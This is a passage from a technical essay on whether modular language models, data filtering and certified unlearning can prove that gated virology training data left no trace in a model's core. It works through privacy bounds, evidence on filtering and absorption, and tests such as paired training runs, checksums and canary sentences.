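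The δ term makes the guarantee fail much sooner. With VaultGemma's figures, δ_k passes 1 at 13 sequences. Because no probability can exceed 1, the guarantee then gives no protection to a group of that size. Thirteen sequences are about 13,000 tokens, roughly one long scientific paper.

To get ε = 1 for the whole domain by this route, the developer would need an ε of about 0.000026 per sequence, 78,000 times smaller than VaultGemma's. Measuring privacy differently doesn't avoid the problem. Huang and Canonne use a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which suits Gaussian noise and has a single constant, ρ. For a group of k records, ρ grows by a factor of k², or about 1.5 billion for the virology corpus.

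Tiwari and colleagues raise the same objection to using differential privacy for access control. Their Reddit domains contain between 3,000 and 900,000 records each. Studies they cite found accuracy losses of 1 to 40 per cent when fine-tuning GPT-2 with ε = 8 to protect only single records. They also point out that differential privacy limits what every user gets from the data, including those allowed to see it.

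There is good reason to expect that the core has learned virology. Differential privacy is meant to hide what is particular to one record while letting the model learn what many records share. The basic facts of virology recur in thousands of papers, so a model trained with DP-SGD can learn them without violating the privacy guarantee. A useless bound alone doesn't show that the core has learned them, because the true influence could be far below the limit.

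### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning protects only the records that someone asks to delete, and it can change the model after the request. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, introduced the idea. Let U be a procedure that takes the trained model, the dataset D and the records X to be deleted, and returns a new model. It is certified if, for every D, X and S:

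Pr[U(A(D), D, X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D without X) ∈ S] + δ

and the same with the two sides exchanged. Exact unlearning is the case in which both constants are zero.

A differentially private model meets this condition without any change, for as many deletions as group privacy allows. A model can also meet it without being differentially private. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new input by finding the most similar one. Deleting an example is easy and exact, but until then the model contains a full copy of it.

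Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues proposed a variant in 2021, which Huang and Canonne also use. It compares U's output on the full model, given a request to delete X, with U's output on a model trained without X, given nothing to delete. This lets U add noise to both models. Under this variant, a procedure that replaces every model with zeros would pass with ε = 0, so a certificate is of little use unless the resulting model still works.

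Deleting a module also fits this definition, with U as the deletion procedure. The proof for a frozen core gives ε = 0. Nobody has proved a value of ε for GRAM, but the methods below are possible ways to get one.

### A Newton step for convex models

Guo and colleagues' method applies to simple models such as logistic regression. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate where training would have ended without the deleted record. If w is the trained parameter vector, Δ the deleted record's gradient at w, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining loss, the new parameters are

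w′ = w + H⁻¹Δ

Suppose a model with one parameter learns from the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss is half the sum of squared errors. Training gives their mean, 5. To delete 9, the developer computes Δ = 5 − 9 = −4 and H = 2, so w′ = 5 − 4/2 = 3, which is exactly the mean of 2 and 4.

The step is exact here because the loss is quadratic. For logistic regression it leaves a small error, and even a tiny error can reveal what the developer deleted. Guo and colleagues hide it by adding a random term to the loss during the original training. Other methods add noise after the step. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, give the usual rule. If the new parameters are provably within a distance d of the retrained ones, the developer adds Gaussian noise to each parameter with standard deviation

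(d/ε) · √(2 · ln(1.25/δ))

The paper's own contribution is to use substitute data when the original data is no longer available. The guarantee then assumes that the developer knows how much the two datasets differ statistically, though in practice the developer has to estimate this.

Guo and colleagues took image features from ResNeXt-101, a large network trained on public photographs, and trained only a linear classifier on top. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent, but the classifier could then handle more than 10,000 deletions before it needed retraining. The certificate doesn't cover the large network's own training data. To cover a whole network, they used a small one with two convolutional layers and trained it with differential privacy.

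The method doesn't extend to a language model's pretraining. The proof needs a strongly convex loss, which curves upwards in every direction and so has a single minimum. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex. Swapping two neurons in an MLP layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the model's behaviour, so any minimum where the two neurons differ implies another minimum with the same loss. The bound on the error also grows roughly with the square of the number of records removed in one step, so the bound for removing 39,000 sequences is about 1.5 billion times the bound for removing one.

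### How many records a model can forget

Deletion capacity is the largest number of records that a method can delete before the model's expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable by more than some tolerance α. Huang and Canonne consider methods that keep nothing from training except the model itself. For convex losses whose gradients have length at most 1, they prove that the capacity is proportional to

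n · ε · α / √(p · ln(1/δ))

where n is the number of training records and p the number of parameters. The result is tight: some method achieves this capacity for every such loss, and for some losses no method can do better.

The theorem doesn't apply to transformers, because their loss isn't convex, but plugging in GRAM's figures gives a sense of scale. With 15.8 million sequences, 800 million parameters, ε = 1, α = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives about 12 sequences, up to an unknown constant. A developer who keeps information about the training data can do better. *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) cites the gap between the two cases as a reason to design methods specifically for unlearning instead of relying on differential privacy.

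*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that some deletions cannot be done accurately using only the model and the deleted records. Different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. Suppose a model stores only the majority label of its training examples. Three positive and two negative examples give the same model as ten positive and two negative ones. If two positive examples are deleted, the stored label should become negative in the first case and stay positive in the second, but the model and the deleted examples are the same in both cases.

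This result leaves open whether a developer who has the retained data, or who has prepared for the deletion, can match a retrained model. Radić and colleagues conclude that a model designed for this kind of unlearning may have to store information that ordinary training discards. A frozen core with a module does this simply, since the core is a stored copy of the model without the gated text.

### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

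Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid assumptions about the loss altogether. Earlier methods for neural networks required at least that the loss be smooth, and most of them also needed to know how smooth. In the main version of the new method, the developer shrinks the trained parameter vector to a maximum length C₀, then fine-tunes on retained data for T steps. Each step limits the gradient to length C₁ and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. With learning rate γ, the required variance of the noise per step is

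σ² = 9 · ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the deleted set, because the original model and the retrained one both start the fine-tuning within C₀ of zero, and so start at most 2C₀ apart. It therefore gives the same result for a whole domain as for a single sequence. In principle, a developer could delete GRAM's virology module, fine-tune the core in this way on general text, and get a real bound for the domain.

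The difficulty is the amount of noise. Over T steps, the noise in each parameter builds up to a standard deviation of 3 · √(ln(1/δ)) · (C₀ + C₁γT)/ε. The starting parameters and all the gradient steps together have a length of at most C₀ + C₁γT. Across p parameters, the noise is therefore longer than everything else in the model by a factor of at least

3 · √(p · ln(1/δ))/ε

For 800 million parameters, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this is about 400,000, whatever the developer chooses for C₀, C₁, γ and T. The paper also has a sharper formula and a version that shrinks the parameters at every step. Sharper accounting can reduce the constant, but the total length of independent noise in every parameter still grows with √p.

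The developer can continue training on retained data without adding noise, because post-processing preserves the guarantee. But if the earlier noise has erased what the model learned, this amounts to pretraining again from random parameters. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues also observe that the method can become noticeably less useful as models grow.

One proposed alternative is to protect the data before training. The developer trains a base model on a protected version of the data, then fine-tunes it on the original. After a deletion request, the developer returns to the base model and fine-tunes it on only the retained records. One protection method tested is to shuffle identifying details among similar records, so that nobody can tell whom a record describes. This suits medical records, but it would be of little use for virology, where the danger comes from what the text teaches.

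Most unlearning methods in use for language models come with no certificate. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of these methods in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* and found that none produces the equivalent of a model retrained without the deleted data.

### Noise only where gated text reaches the core

A modular model has an advantage that these methods don't use, because the developer knows in advance which training steps involve gated text. Tiwari and colleagues suggest exploiting this. They define ε-non-interference, which treats whole domains as the protected unit. Let o and o′ be a model's answers to the same query after training on two datasets that agree on every domain the user may access. For every set of outputs O:

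e^(−ε) ≤ Pr[o ∈ O] / Pr[o′ ∈ O] ≤ e^ε

They leave the design of a system that satisfies this to future work. The definition covers one query at a time, so the leakage can add up over many queries. A thousand answers at ε = 0.01 each could reach a total ε of 10. A bound on the core's parameters would cover any number of queries.

Such a bound is possible in principle with a small change to GRAM. Whenever a core update depends on gated text or on a module, the program limits the whole update to length C and adds noise with standard deviation σC to each parameter. The limit applies to the combined effect of all the virology sequences in a batch, so their number doesn't matter. All other updates depend only on the core and the general text, so they count as post-processing and need no noise. The developer also has to fix the schedule in advance and close the other side channels, as with a frozen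 core.

Suppose T updates need noise. Comparing this core with one trained in the same way but with those updates replaced by pure noise, the total privacy cost is at most

ρ = T/(2σ²), with ε = ρ + 2 · √(ρ · ln(1/δ))

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, ρ has to be about 0.012, which makes σ about 6.5 · √T. The gated updates can move the core by at most T · C, while the noise in each parameter builds up to σC · √T, or about 6.5 · T · C. Over 800 million parameters, the noise vector is about 184,000 times as long as the largest possible contribution from the gated text. Raising ε to 10 reduces the noise only about ninefold. A tiny C would make the noise harmless, but the core would then learn practically nothing from the gated text.

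VaultGemma can tolerate its noise because each step combines about 518,000 protected records. If their gradients all pointed the same way, the sum would have length 518,000 · C, while the noise across a billion parameters has length about 19,000 · C. This averaging isn't possible when the whole domain is one record.

A small ε conflicts with letting the core benefit from gated text, however cleverly the noise is designed. Suppose that only one in a thousand cores trained without gated text reaches a certain score. With ε = 1 for the whole domain, at most 2.7 in a thousand served cores can reach it, plus δ. Roland and colleagues let the core learn from gated text because it improved the scores, but a small ε rules out any improvement clearly larger than the normal variation between runs. A developer who wants a small ε might as well freeze the core, which makes ε zero.

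Noise does less harm when gated text affects only a single decision. Suppose the developer is again choosing among eight cores by their virology scores, which run from 0 to 1. Picking each core with probability proportional to e^(ε · score/2) makes the choice differentially private with respect to the whole domain. At ε = 1, a core that scores 1 is only 1.65 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0, so the choice is not much better than a uniformly random one, but the noise does not damage the cores.

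### Bounds for a particular training run

General theorems have to cover the worst possible data, so a bound calculated for one training run might be much tighter. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) calculate a region that contains every set of parameters the run could have produced if someone had removed, added or changed a limited number of records. In the simplest version, the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter and updates both at every training step.

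In the earlier toy model with one parameter, the limits are −0.1 and 0.1 after the gated example and shrink to within 0.0000027 of zero by the end of training. These limits correctly bound the distance, but the parameter's sign still reveals the secret. Adding noise by the usual rule would turn the distance bound into a bound on influence. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.000028, which would hardly affect the model's predictions.

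The limits are harder to keep tight in a large network, because uncertainty in the parameters makes every later gradient uncertain too. The limits can then drift much further apart than the real parameters would. Sosnin and colleagues describe their bounds as sound but incomplete, meaning the region always contains the parameters that training could produce but may be far too big. Even if the limits for an 800-million-parameter core allowed each parameter to change by only 0.001, the total distance could be 28. The same rule would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 300 in every parameter, which would destroy the model.

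Xiao and colleagues bound a model's outputs instead. Their method, SALA, adjusts an approximately unlearned model until its score on each record (for text, the loss per token) looks typical of models retrained without the deleted records. They then bound how much the distribution of that score can differ from the one retraining would give, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

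With typical settings, the theorem gives a bound of about 0.10, which here means ε = 0 and δ = 0.10 for a single score. An attacker who uses only that score could succeed at most 10 percentage points more often than against a retrained model. The proof assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the developer knows exactly what retraining would produce. In practice the developer has to estimate this, and the measured difference was about 0.11, slightly above the bound. The bound also doesn't cover the parameters or the model's answers to other prompts. A core could match a retrained model's loss on a deleted virology passage and still reveal the passage's contents when asked about them in different words.

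## Why removing the data does not remove the knowledge

A developer who freezes the core before training on gated text can prove that the text had no influence on it. It is tempting to conclude that nobody could get restricted virology out of such a core, but the warning that Bogen and colleagues give about retraining applies here too. The argument against that conclusion has four premises:

1. The proof covers only the text that someone labelled as gated.
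2. Some text that teaches restricted knowledge doesn't have that label.
3. Some restricted knowledge follows from permitted text.
4. Users can supply some of it themselves when they use the model.

The first is true by definition, because the no-influence formula varies the gated text and holds the retained text fixed. The others are empirical claims. Any one of them would defeat the conclusion, but each has a reasonable reply.

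### How much restricted text a filter misses

*Deep Ignorance* describes a filter that flagged any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178. The researchers built the blocklist by having a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on subjects related to biological weapons. On a labelled test set, the filter caught 98 per cent of the restricted documents (its recall). Its precision was 44 per cent, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

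Missing 2 per cent of GRAM's 40 million virology tokens would leave 800,000 in the general text, which may still matter. Roland and colleagues use fewer, half a million, to try to restore removed knowledge by fine-tuning, although a model presumably learns less from text scattered through a long pretraining run than from the same text concentrated in fine-tuning.

The miss rate on ordinary web pages could be higher. The test set consists of scientific papers, versions of them that a language model rewrote as lectures, exams or articles, and some web pages. The researchers chose the web pages from ones the blocklist had already flagged, so none of them could count as a miss. Adding them raised the measured recall from 98.02 to 98.21 per cent, as expected if the blocklist caught every one. The figure therefore doesn't cover restricted web pages that contain fewer than two of the listed terms.

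Labelling generously reduces the problem, and the low precision reflects a deliberate choice to do so. The strictest filter removed 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents, yet the average score on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.1 to 55.5 per cent. Mistaken labels do even less harm in a modular model, because a harmless paper labelled as virology goes to the virology module, where vetted users still benefit from it. But generous labelling mostly catches more text of the kind the filter already targets, and does little about a forum post that explains a laboratory technique in everyday words.

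### Training with half the labels missing

Roland and colleagues ran a much harsher test on models of 400 million parameters, with half the labels missing. Filtering and the frozen core with adapters both treated the unlabelled half as general text, while GRAM switched on all four modules for unlabelled batches and trained both the core and the modules on them.

The frozen core did no better than filtering. Its compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.85, against 0.60 for GRAM. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, against 0.99 for filtering, so a generally weaker core probably explains only a small part of the difference. Roland and colleagues had to resize the network to get good results. They tested only the core by itself, so it is unclear how well the modules would work for vetted users under these conditions.

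*Beyond Data Filtering* found a similar pattern with SGTM, the method that reserves a few neurons and attention heads for the gated subject. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, filtering quickly became less effective once the filter missed a little Spanish. When 1 per cent of the Spanish (about 7 million tokens) was unlabelled, SGTM's core was still almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained with a perfect filter. However, its English was weaker, at about the level that the model with the 99 per cent filter had reached after four-fifths of its training.

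The Wikipedia experiment had more realistic labelling errors, because an existing classifier gave each article a single topic. An article on medicine might contain a lot of biology without the biology label. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. SGTM was worse at predicting biology articles than either filtered model. On the neighbouring subjects, it did better than the strict filter and worse than the weak one. It seems to have learned some medicine from the medical articles while keeping much of their biology out of the core.

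### The absorption hypothesis

Both papers attribute these results to "absorption". Training on labelled virology text first makes the virology module good at predicting virology. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology passage, the module is active and already predicts much of the text, so what the model learns from the passage collects mainly in the module and is removed when the module is deleted.

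A toy model shows how this could work. Suppose that the core has one parameter θ, the module has one parameter φ, and both start at 0. Their sum is the model's estimate of a restricted quantity whose true value is 1. Labelled examples update only φ, while unlabelled examples update both by the same small amount. If a share u of the examples is unlabelled, θ grows u times as fast as φ, and learning stops when they add up to 1. The core therefore ends with

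θ = u/(1 + u)

The core holds a third of the answer if half the examples are unlabelled, and about 1 per cent of it if 1 per cent are. Filtering has no module to learn part of the answer, so with enough training θ reaches 1 no matter how few examples escape the filter. This matches the experiments, in which filtering deteriorated much faster than SGTM as labels went missing.

But the toy model's result depends heavily on the two parts being the same size. If ten core parameters contributed to the estimate, the core would end up with five-sixths of the answer when half the examples are unlabelled. In the GRAM experiment, the core's MLP was 76 times as wide as a module. If absorption is the right explanation, something beyond the simple sharing in the toy model must keep knowledge out of the core.

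The direct evidence for absorption is mixed. *Beyond Data Filtering* treats its gradient measurements as confirmation, but Spanish and English affected the core about equally, which absorption would not predict. Roland and colleagues call absorption a hypothesis and say they don't know whether it will survive direct investigation.

The benefit also may not persist with realistic label errors. When labels are missing at random, most facts in the unlabelled text also appear somewhere in the labelled text, so the module can learn them first. A real filter tends to miss whole kinds of text, such as documents in a language it handles badly. In the toy model, a fact with no labelled examples ends up half in the core, even when the core and module are the same size. In their blog post, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues leave non-random errors to future research.

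The Wikipedia experiment is a partial exception, because a real classifier made the errors. But the same classifier also chose the biology articles for the test. If it consistently missed some type of biology, the test would probably omit that type too.

### When the method with the proof removes less

The proof for a frozen core still holds when half the labels are missing. But it shows only that the labelled virology had no influence on the core, which still learns from the unlabelled virology. GRAM has no such proof, but it removed considerably more virology knowledge in this experiment.

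This conflict is hard to avoid because absorption requires that a module trained on gated text be active while the core learns from unlabelled text, which the proof does not allow.

A developer might be able to use absorption to improve the labels instead. They could train a small GRAM model, find unlabelled documents that its virology module helps to predict, and label those as gated. They could then train a new core from scratch on the remaining documents and freeze it. The proof would cover more of the relevant text, but it would have to take the new labels as given, because the original gated text would have influenced which documents stayed in the general corpus. It is an open question whether this would find the documents that ordinary classifiers miss.

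The better choice depends on what the developer wants to protect. A hospital knows which files are patient records, so its labels may be nearly perfect and the proof is worth having. Virology information is scattered across the web and hard to label accurately, so a method that tolerates labeling errors may well be safer than one whose proof assumes correct labels.

### What a model can work out from permitted text

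Even if every document is labelled correctly, a model might infer the removed knowledge from the data that remains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a language model can learn a fact that no training document states. They gave five well-known cities code names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the city's approximate distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away.

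Although no single statement identified a city, the fine-tuned models could name City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food without writing out any reasoning. They consistently did better than a baseline designed to allow for lucky guesses. In other tasks, models worked out a coin's bias from individual flips, or a function's definition from examples of its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them.

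The experiment made the inference fairly easy. The model saw thousands of consistent hints and already knew about Paris, so it only had to connect a new name with a familiar place. Working out an unfamiliar laboratory procedure from a few passing remarks would be much harder. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures. But both models are old, and current ones can reason at length before answering. The study shows that removing every explicit statement of a fact may not prevent a model from learning it, but it provides little evidence of how much a current model could infer.

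Ghosal and colleagues found something similar in ordinary text. They took facts that appeared in only one Wikipedia article and retrained a model without that article. They call the facts the retrained model could still predict "inferred facts". The model might derive such a fact from general knowledge or from a similar article. For example, a model that has learned that a village is in Normandy can predict that its residents speak French.

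NULLs, models with separate "sink" neurons for each article, also kept the inferred facts when the article's sinks were turned off. This is correct behaviour if the goal is to match a model retrained without the article. But the test for an inferred fact only requires the model to give the right answer a higher probability than the average plausible wrong one, so some inferred facts are probably lucky guesses.

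### What filtered models can still do

A low enough score after filtering would be some evidence that inference doesn't matter much in practice. The filtered models' compute ratio of 0.78 on removed story topics is a poor measure of inference, because most of it probably comes from ordinary English.

*Deep Ignorance* has more informative results, from models with 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, after removing 405 that three other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the two main filtered models 34 and 35 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy.

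The result was different when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. The unfiltered model scored 36 per cent, and the most strictly filtered model scored 24 per cent, about the same as guessing. Much of the filtered models' remaining score on the multiple-choice version may therefore have come from eliminating wrong options. Unfamiliarity with the format doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since extra practice on other multiple-choice questions raised a filtered model's score by only 2 points. These results are the best evidence that filtering can keep specific facts out of a model, at least a fairly weak one.

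It may be harder to keep knowledge out of stronger models, although the compute ratio on removed domains falls as models grow, which looks like better removal. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve mainly by learning general features of language, which a filtered model learns too. Larger baseline models increasingly learn things specific to the restricted domain, so the filtered model falls further behind.

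But the filtered model still improves with scale. Suppose that at a small size, the baseline has a loss of 3.5 on virology and the filtered model has 3.6. With α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, as in the earlier example, the compute ratio is (3.5/3.6)¹⁰, about 0.75. At a larger size, the losses might be 2.5 and 2.65, which gives a ratio of 0.56. The ratio has fallen even though the larger filtered model predicts virology far better than the small one did. Someone trying to misuse the model cares about its absolute ability, not its ability relative to the baseline.

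### The entanglement objection

A developer could try to prevent inference by gating more text. If the core can infer restricted virology from general microbiology, the developer can put the microbiology in the module too. But the public also needs microbiology, so it is hard to know where to stop. Roland and colleagues list this overlap among GRAM's limitations, and even a perfect copy of a filtered model would have it.

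In the Wikipedia experiment, removing medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology reduced what the model learned about biology, but it also made the model worse at the other three subjects.

In *Deep Ignorance*, removing 8 per cent of the documents hardly affected general performance, which is encouraging for filtering. But three of the four benchmarks in the average test common sense or reading, and none measures whether a model can help with advanced biological research. The models were also too weak to be much use for such research, or to infer much from the general biology they had retained. The objection is therefore still unresolved for strong models, where it matters most.

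### Knowledge supplied when the model is used

The no-influence proof covers only the model's parameters, and a user can supply missing information in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that a model can behave as if it knows something it has unlearned when the prompt explains it. They conclude that even exact unlearning can't replace checks on the model's inputs and outputs.

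*Deep Ignorance* tested this by having another language model write one question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question would be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. They had kept the general ability to read and use a scientific text, which also makes them useful for harmless work. *Beyond Data Filtering* predicts that SGTM will have the same weakness.

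The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a kind of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. It made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no defence they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

These results may overstate the danger. As the researchers note, someone who can find the right document to give the model could also read it themselves. The model helps most when the person can't understand the document or when the answer requires combining many documents.

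An exchange published with the LessWrong version of the post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues is about whether GRAM would still be useful once more capable models can keep learning or rederive whatever is missing. The reply is that it would. If users had to supply large amounts of virology, the developer of a closed model could notice and intervene before the model gave dangerous instructions. Processing millions of tokens of virology for each task would also take more computation than using a model that had already learned it.

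Both points are sound for a model that runs on the developer's servers. Monitoring doesn't help once the developer has released the weights, because users can then run the model privately. The computation required also depends on the task. Recreating broad expertise might take much of a 40-million-token corpus, but explaining a single method might take one 13,000-token paper.

### What a proof of ignorance would need

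To prove that a core lacks a particular fact, a developer would have to limit what the permitted text reveals about it. Let X be the fact, R the retained text and Z whatever the attacker already knows or can look up. If the gated text had no influence, the core depends only on R and on random choices made during training. As long as those choices are independent of X and Z, then

Pr[the attacker guesses X] ≤ E[max over x of Pr(X = x | R, Z)]

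where E is the average over possible values of R and Z. The right-hand side is the success rate of an ideal reasoner who has read all of the retained text and everything the attacker has. Using the core can't do better than that. For the random six-digit access code, the limit is one in a million, as before, if R and Z contain no clue. If a retained page gives the first two digits, it rises to one in 10,000.

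The formula is much less useful for science because it requires a probability for each possible answer, and scientific facts, such as the incubation period of measles, are not chosen at random. A developer could estimate how uncertain a well-informed reader would be, but the bound would then be only as accurate as that estimate.

General chemistry and physics might determine the answer to a restricted question even if working it out would take centuries. The ideal reasoner has unlimited time, so in that case the limit is 1 and has no effect.

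Cryptographers face a similar problem, since a public encryption key usually determines the matching private key. They assume that computing the private key would take too long. That computation is an exactly defined mathematical problem, which researchers have spent decades trying to solve quickly. Deriving a particular protocol from general biology has no comparable definition, and it gets easier as models improve.

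How plausible a useful bound is depends on the kind of knowledge:

- **Random codes and keys.** The developer knows how many possibilities there were and can search the retained text for copies. A proof is realistic if the search is thorough and the attacker has no other source.
- **Results of particular experiments.** *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works best for precise knowledge that comes from a small number of documents. If general theory leaves four equally likely outcomes, however, anyone can guess the right one a quarter of the time. The bound rests on an expert's judgement that the theory leaves no fewer.
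- **Recipes.** Many of the steps may be standard techniques that appear in permitted textbooks. Suppose a procedure has ten steps and the core gets each one right with an independent probability of 0.8. It then gets the whole procedure right about 11 per cent of the time. If the attacker looks up five of the steps, this rises to 33 per cent. A bound would need a crucial step that is both hard to infer and hard to find elsewhere.
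- **General skills.** A core can learn to troubleshoot experiments or write programs from almost anywhere. GRAM's gated domains include 40 million tokens of Lisp, but its general text contains 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages, and much of what makes someone good at those also helps with Lisp. To prove that the core could never become a competent Lisp programmer, the developer would have to limit what it can learn about programming from all of that code.

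## Tests that can show gated data reached the core

The claim that gated text had no influence on the core is testable because it implies exact results. It is harder to test what the core could work out about virology from the rest of its training data. Testing is worthwhile even with a proof, because a bug in the training program can make the actual training differ from the procedure in the proof. A failed test can refute the claim, but a test may also pass because it was too weak to find a leak.

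### Training the core twice

In the strongest test, the developer trains the model twice with the same program, random seeds and general text, but with different gated text. If the computation is deterministic, an isolated core will be identical in both runs, so a single differing bit shows that the core isn't isolated. This test follows from the definition of non-interference that Tiwari and colleagues give, though they don't propose the test themselves.

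The two gated corpora should have the same number of documents and tokens. Otherwise, a shared batch counter or random number generator could make the cores differ even if the content of the gated text had no effect. The corpora should otherwise differ as much as possible. For example, one could be virology text and the other random tokens, because text with unusually large gradients is more likely to reveal a clipping step that the core and modules share.

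The main practical obstacle is that computers round when they add decimals, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order they become available, and thousands of training steps can amplify the differences. Deterministic settings fix the order for many operations but usually slow training somewhat. The developer also needs a control, a pair of runs with identical gated text. If those two cores differ, a difference in the main test doesn't prove that gated data reached the core.

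The other obstacle is the computation needed for a second pretraining run, but a short run with a small model can reveal many bugs. Training a 26-million-parameter model twice on 10 million tokens takes about 1/25,000 of the computation for GRAM's 800-million-parameter run, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Shared optimizers and unshielded embeddings affect nearly every gated step, so they should show up within a few hundred steps. The small run has to use the same code as the full run and divide the work among processors the same way.

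A short test run can miss rare events that let gated data affect the core. For example, some programs that train with 16-bit numbers skip a step for the whole model when any gradient becomes too large to represent. If a virology passage triggers this, the core also misses that update and ends up different, but a short run may never include such a passage. Runs that start from finished datasets also can't show whether gated data influenced the core through the tokenizer or the removal of duplicates.

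Saving a checksum (a short number computed from all the core's parameters) after every step helps locate a leak. In a version of GRAM with p_as = 0 and p_cr = 0.2, the two cores would stay identical through the gated batches and first differ at a general batch with a trained module switched on. Once all the modules have trained, the chance of 20 general batches in a row running without a module is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent, so the leak would appear quickly. With the published setting of p_as = 0.5, the cores would differ after the first few gated batches, as the design intends.

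### Checking each gated batch

Another check takes less compute and works during the real training run. The program computes a checksum of the core's parameters and its optimizer's running averages before and after each gated batch, and the two checksums should match. This needs neither a second run nor deterministic arithmetic, because the program should not write to those values at all during a gated batch. AdamW keeps two averages per parameter, so a core of 800 million parameters has 2.4 billion numbers to check, or 9.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. A modern graphics processor can read that much in well under a second.

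Roland and colleagues use separate optimizers, so it is easy to tell which averages belong to the core. The check would also show whether momentum moves SGTM's core on gated batches.

If one step combines gated and general micro-batches, the general ones are supposed to change the core, so the developer should compare the core's accumulated gradient before and after each gated micro-batch. A similar comparison for the modules could confirm or rule out the mixing that Roland and colleagues suspect caused GRAM's worse scores under uniform accumulation.

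The check misses the indirect route, in which a module takes part in a general batch and affects the core's gradient. To cover that, the developer can compute the core's update twice on a sample of general batches, replacing the modules' parameters with random numbers the second time. If the two updates differ by more than rounding error, the core is learning from the modules. Like the paired-run test, these checks are derived from the conditions for non-interference.

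### Planting random facts

A developer can also test whether gated data reached the core by planting canaries, which are random, meaningless records, in that data before training. For a two-way canary, the developer writes two versions of a sentence, such as "The freezer in Harrow Lane has a copper handle" and the same sentence with "walnut" instead of "copper", and flips a coin to decide which one goes into the gated corpus. A thousand such sentences of 20 tokens each would make up 0.05 per cent of GRAM's virology text. After training, the developer deletes the modules and checks which version of each sentence the core gives the higher probability.

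If the gated text had no influence, the core is independent of the coin flips, so each choice is right with probability 1/2. The number of correct choices then follows a binomial distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation √(1000 · 0.5 · 0.5) = 15.8. An unrelated tendency to choose "copper" doesn't bias the test, because the coin was equally likely to select "walnut". An isolated core has a 4.7 per cent chance of getting 527 or more right, so a score that high is grounds to reject isolation at the 5 per cent level.

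The table shows how likely the test is to catch a core that has learned a little about the planted facts.

| Planted facts | Correct answers needed | Chance of detection if true accuracy is 52% | Chance of detection if true accuracy is 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59 | 10% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 34% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 99% | over 99.9% |

About one isolated core in twenty would fail by chance, so someone who tests many cores needs a stricter threshold. With 1,000 facts, an isolated core has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring 550 or more.

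A very low score also shows that gated data influenced the core. Some methods use gated text to suppress knowledge and could teach a core to avoid the planted answers. The developer can therefore count 468 or fewer correct answers as a failure, as well as 532 or more, which keeps the false alarm rate just under 5 per cent.

As a control, the developer should also ask the same questions with the module switched on. If the complete model also scores about 500, it never learned the planted facts, so the core's score can't show whether gated data reached the core. Repeating each canary several times in the gated corpus makes it easier to learn.

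### From a score to a lower bound on ε

A differential privacy theorem gives an upper limit on ε, and a canary test can give a lower limit. Older tests found a lower limit by training hundreds of models with and without one record and comparing the results. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, proved that using many independently chosen records in a single run can work nearly as well, as long as δ is small.

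Their argument starts from the odds on each coin flip, which are even before training. With δ = 0, differential privacy allows the finished model to shift those odds by a factor of at most e^ε, even for someone who already knows the other flips. Each guess is therefore right with probability at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The number of correct guesses is then no more likely to reach a given total than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). Suppose the core gets 600 of 1,000 canaries right. If ε were 0.29, each guess would be right at most 57.2 per cent of the time, and the chance of 600 or more correct guesses would be at most about 4 per cent. Repeating the calculation for other values rules out every ε below about 0.3 with 95 per cent confidence. Solving e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 0.6 would give 0.41, but that doesn't allow for luck.

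This figure applies to replacing one record with another, since every planted sentence is present in one version or the other. The more common definition concerns adding or removing a single record. A replacement counts as two such changes, so the lower bound under that definition is only about 0.15.

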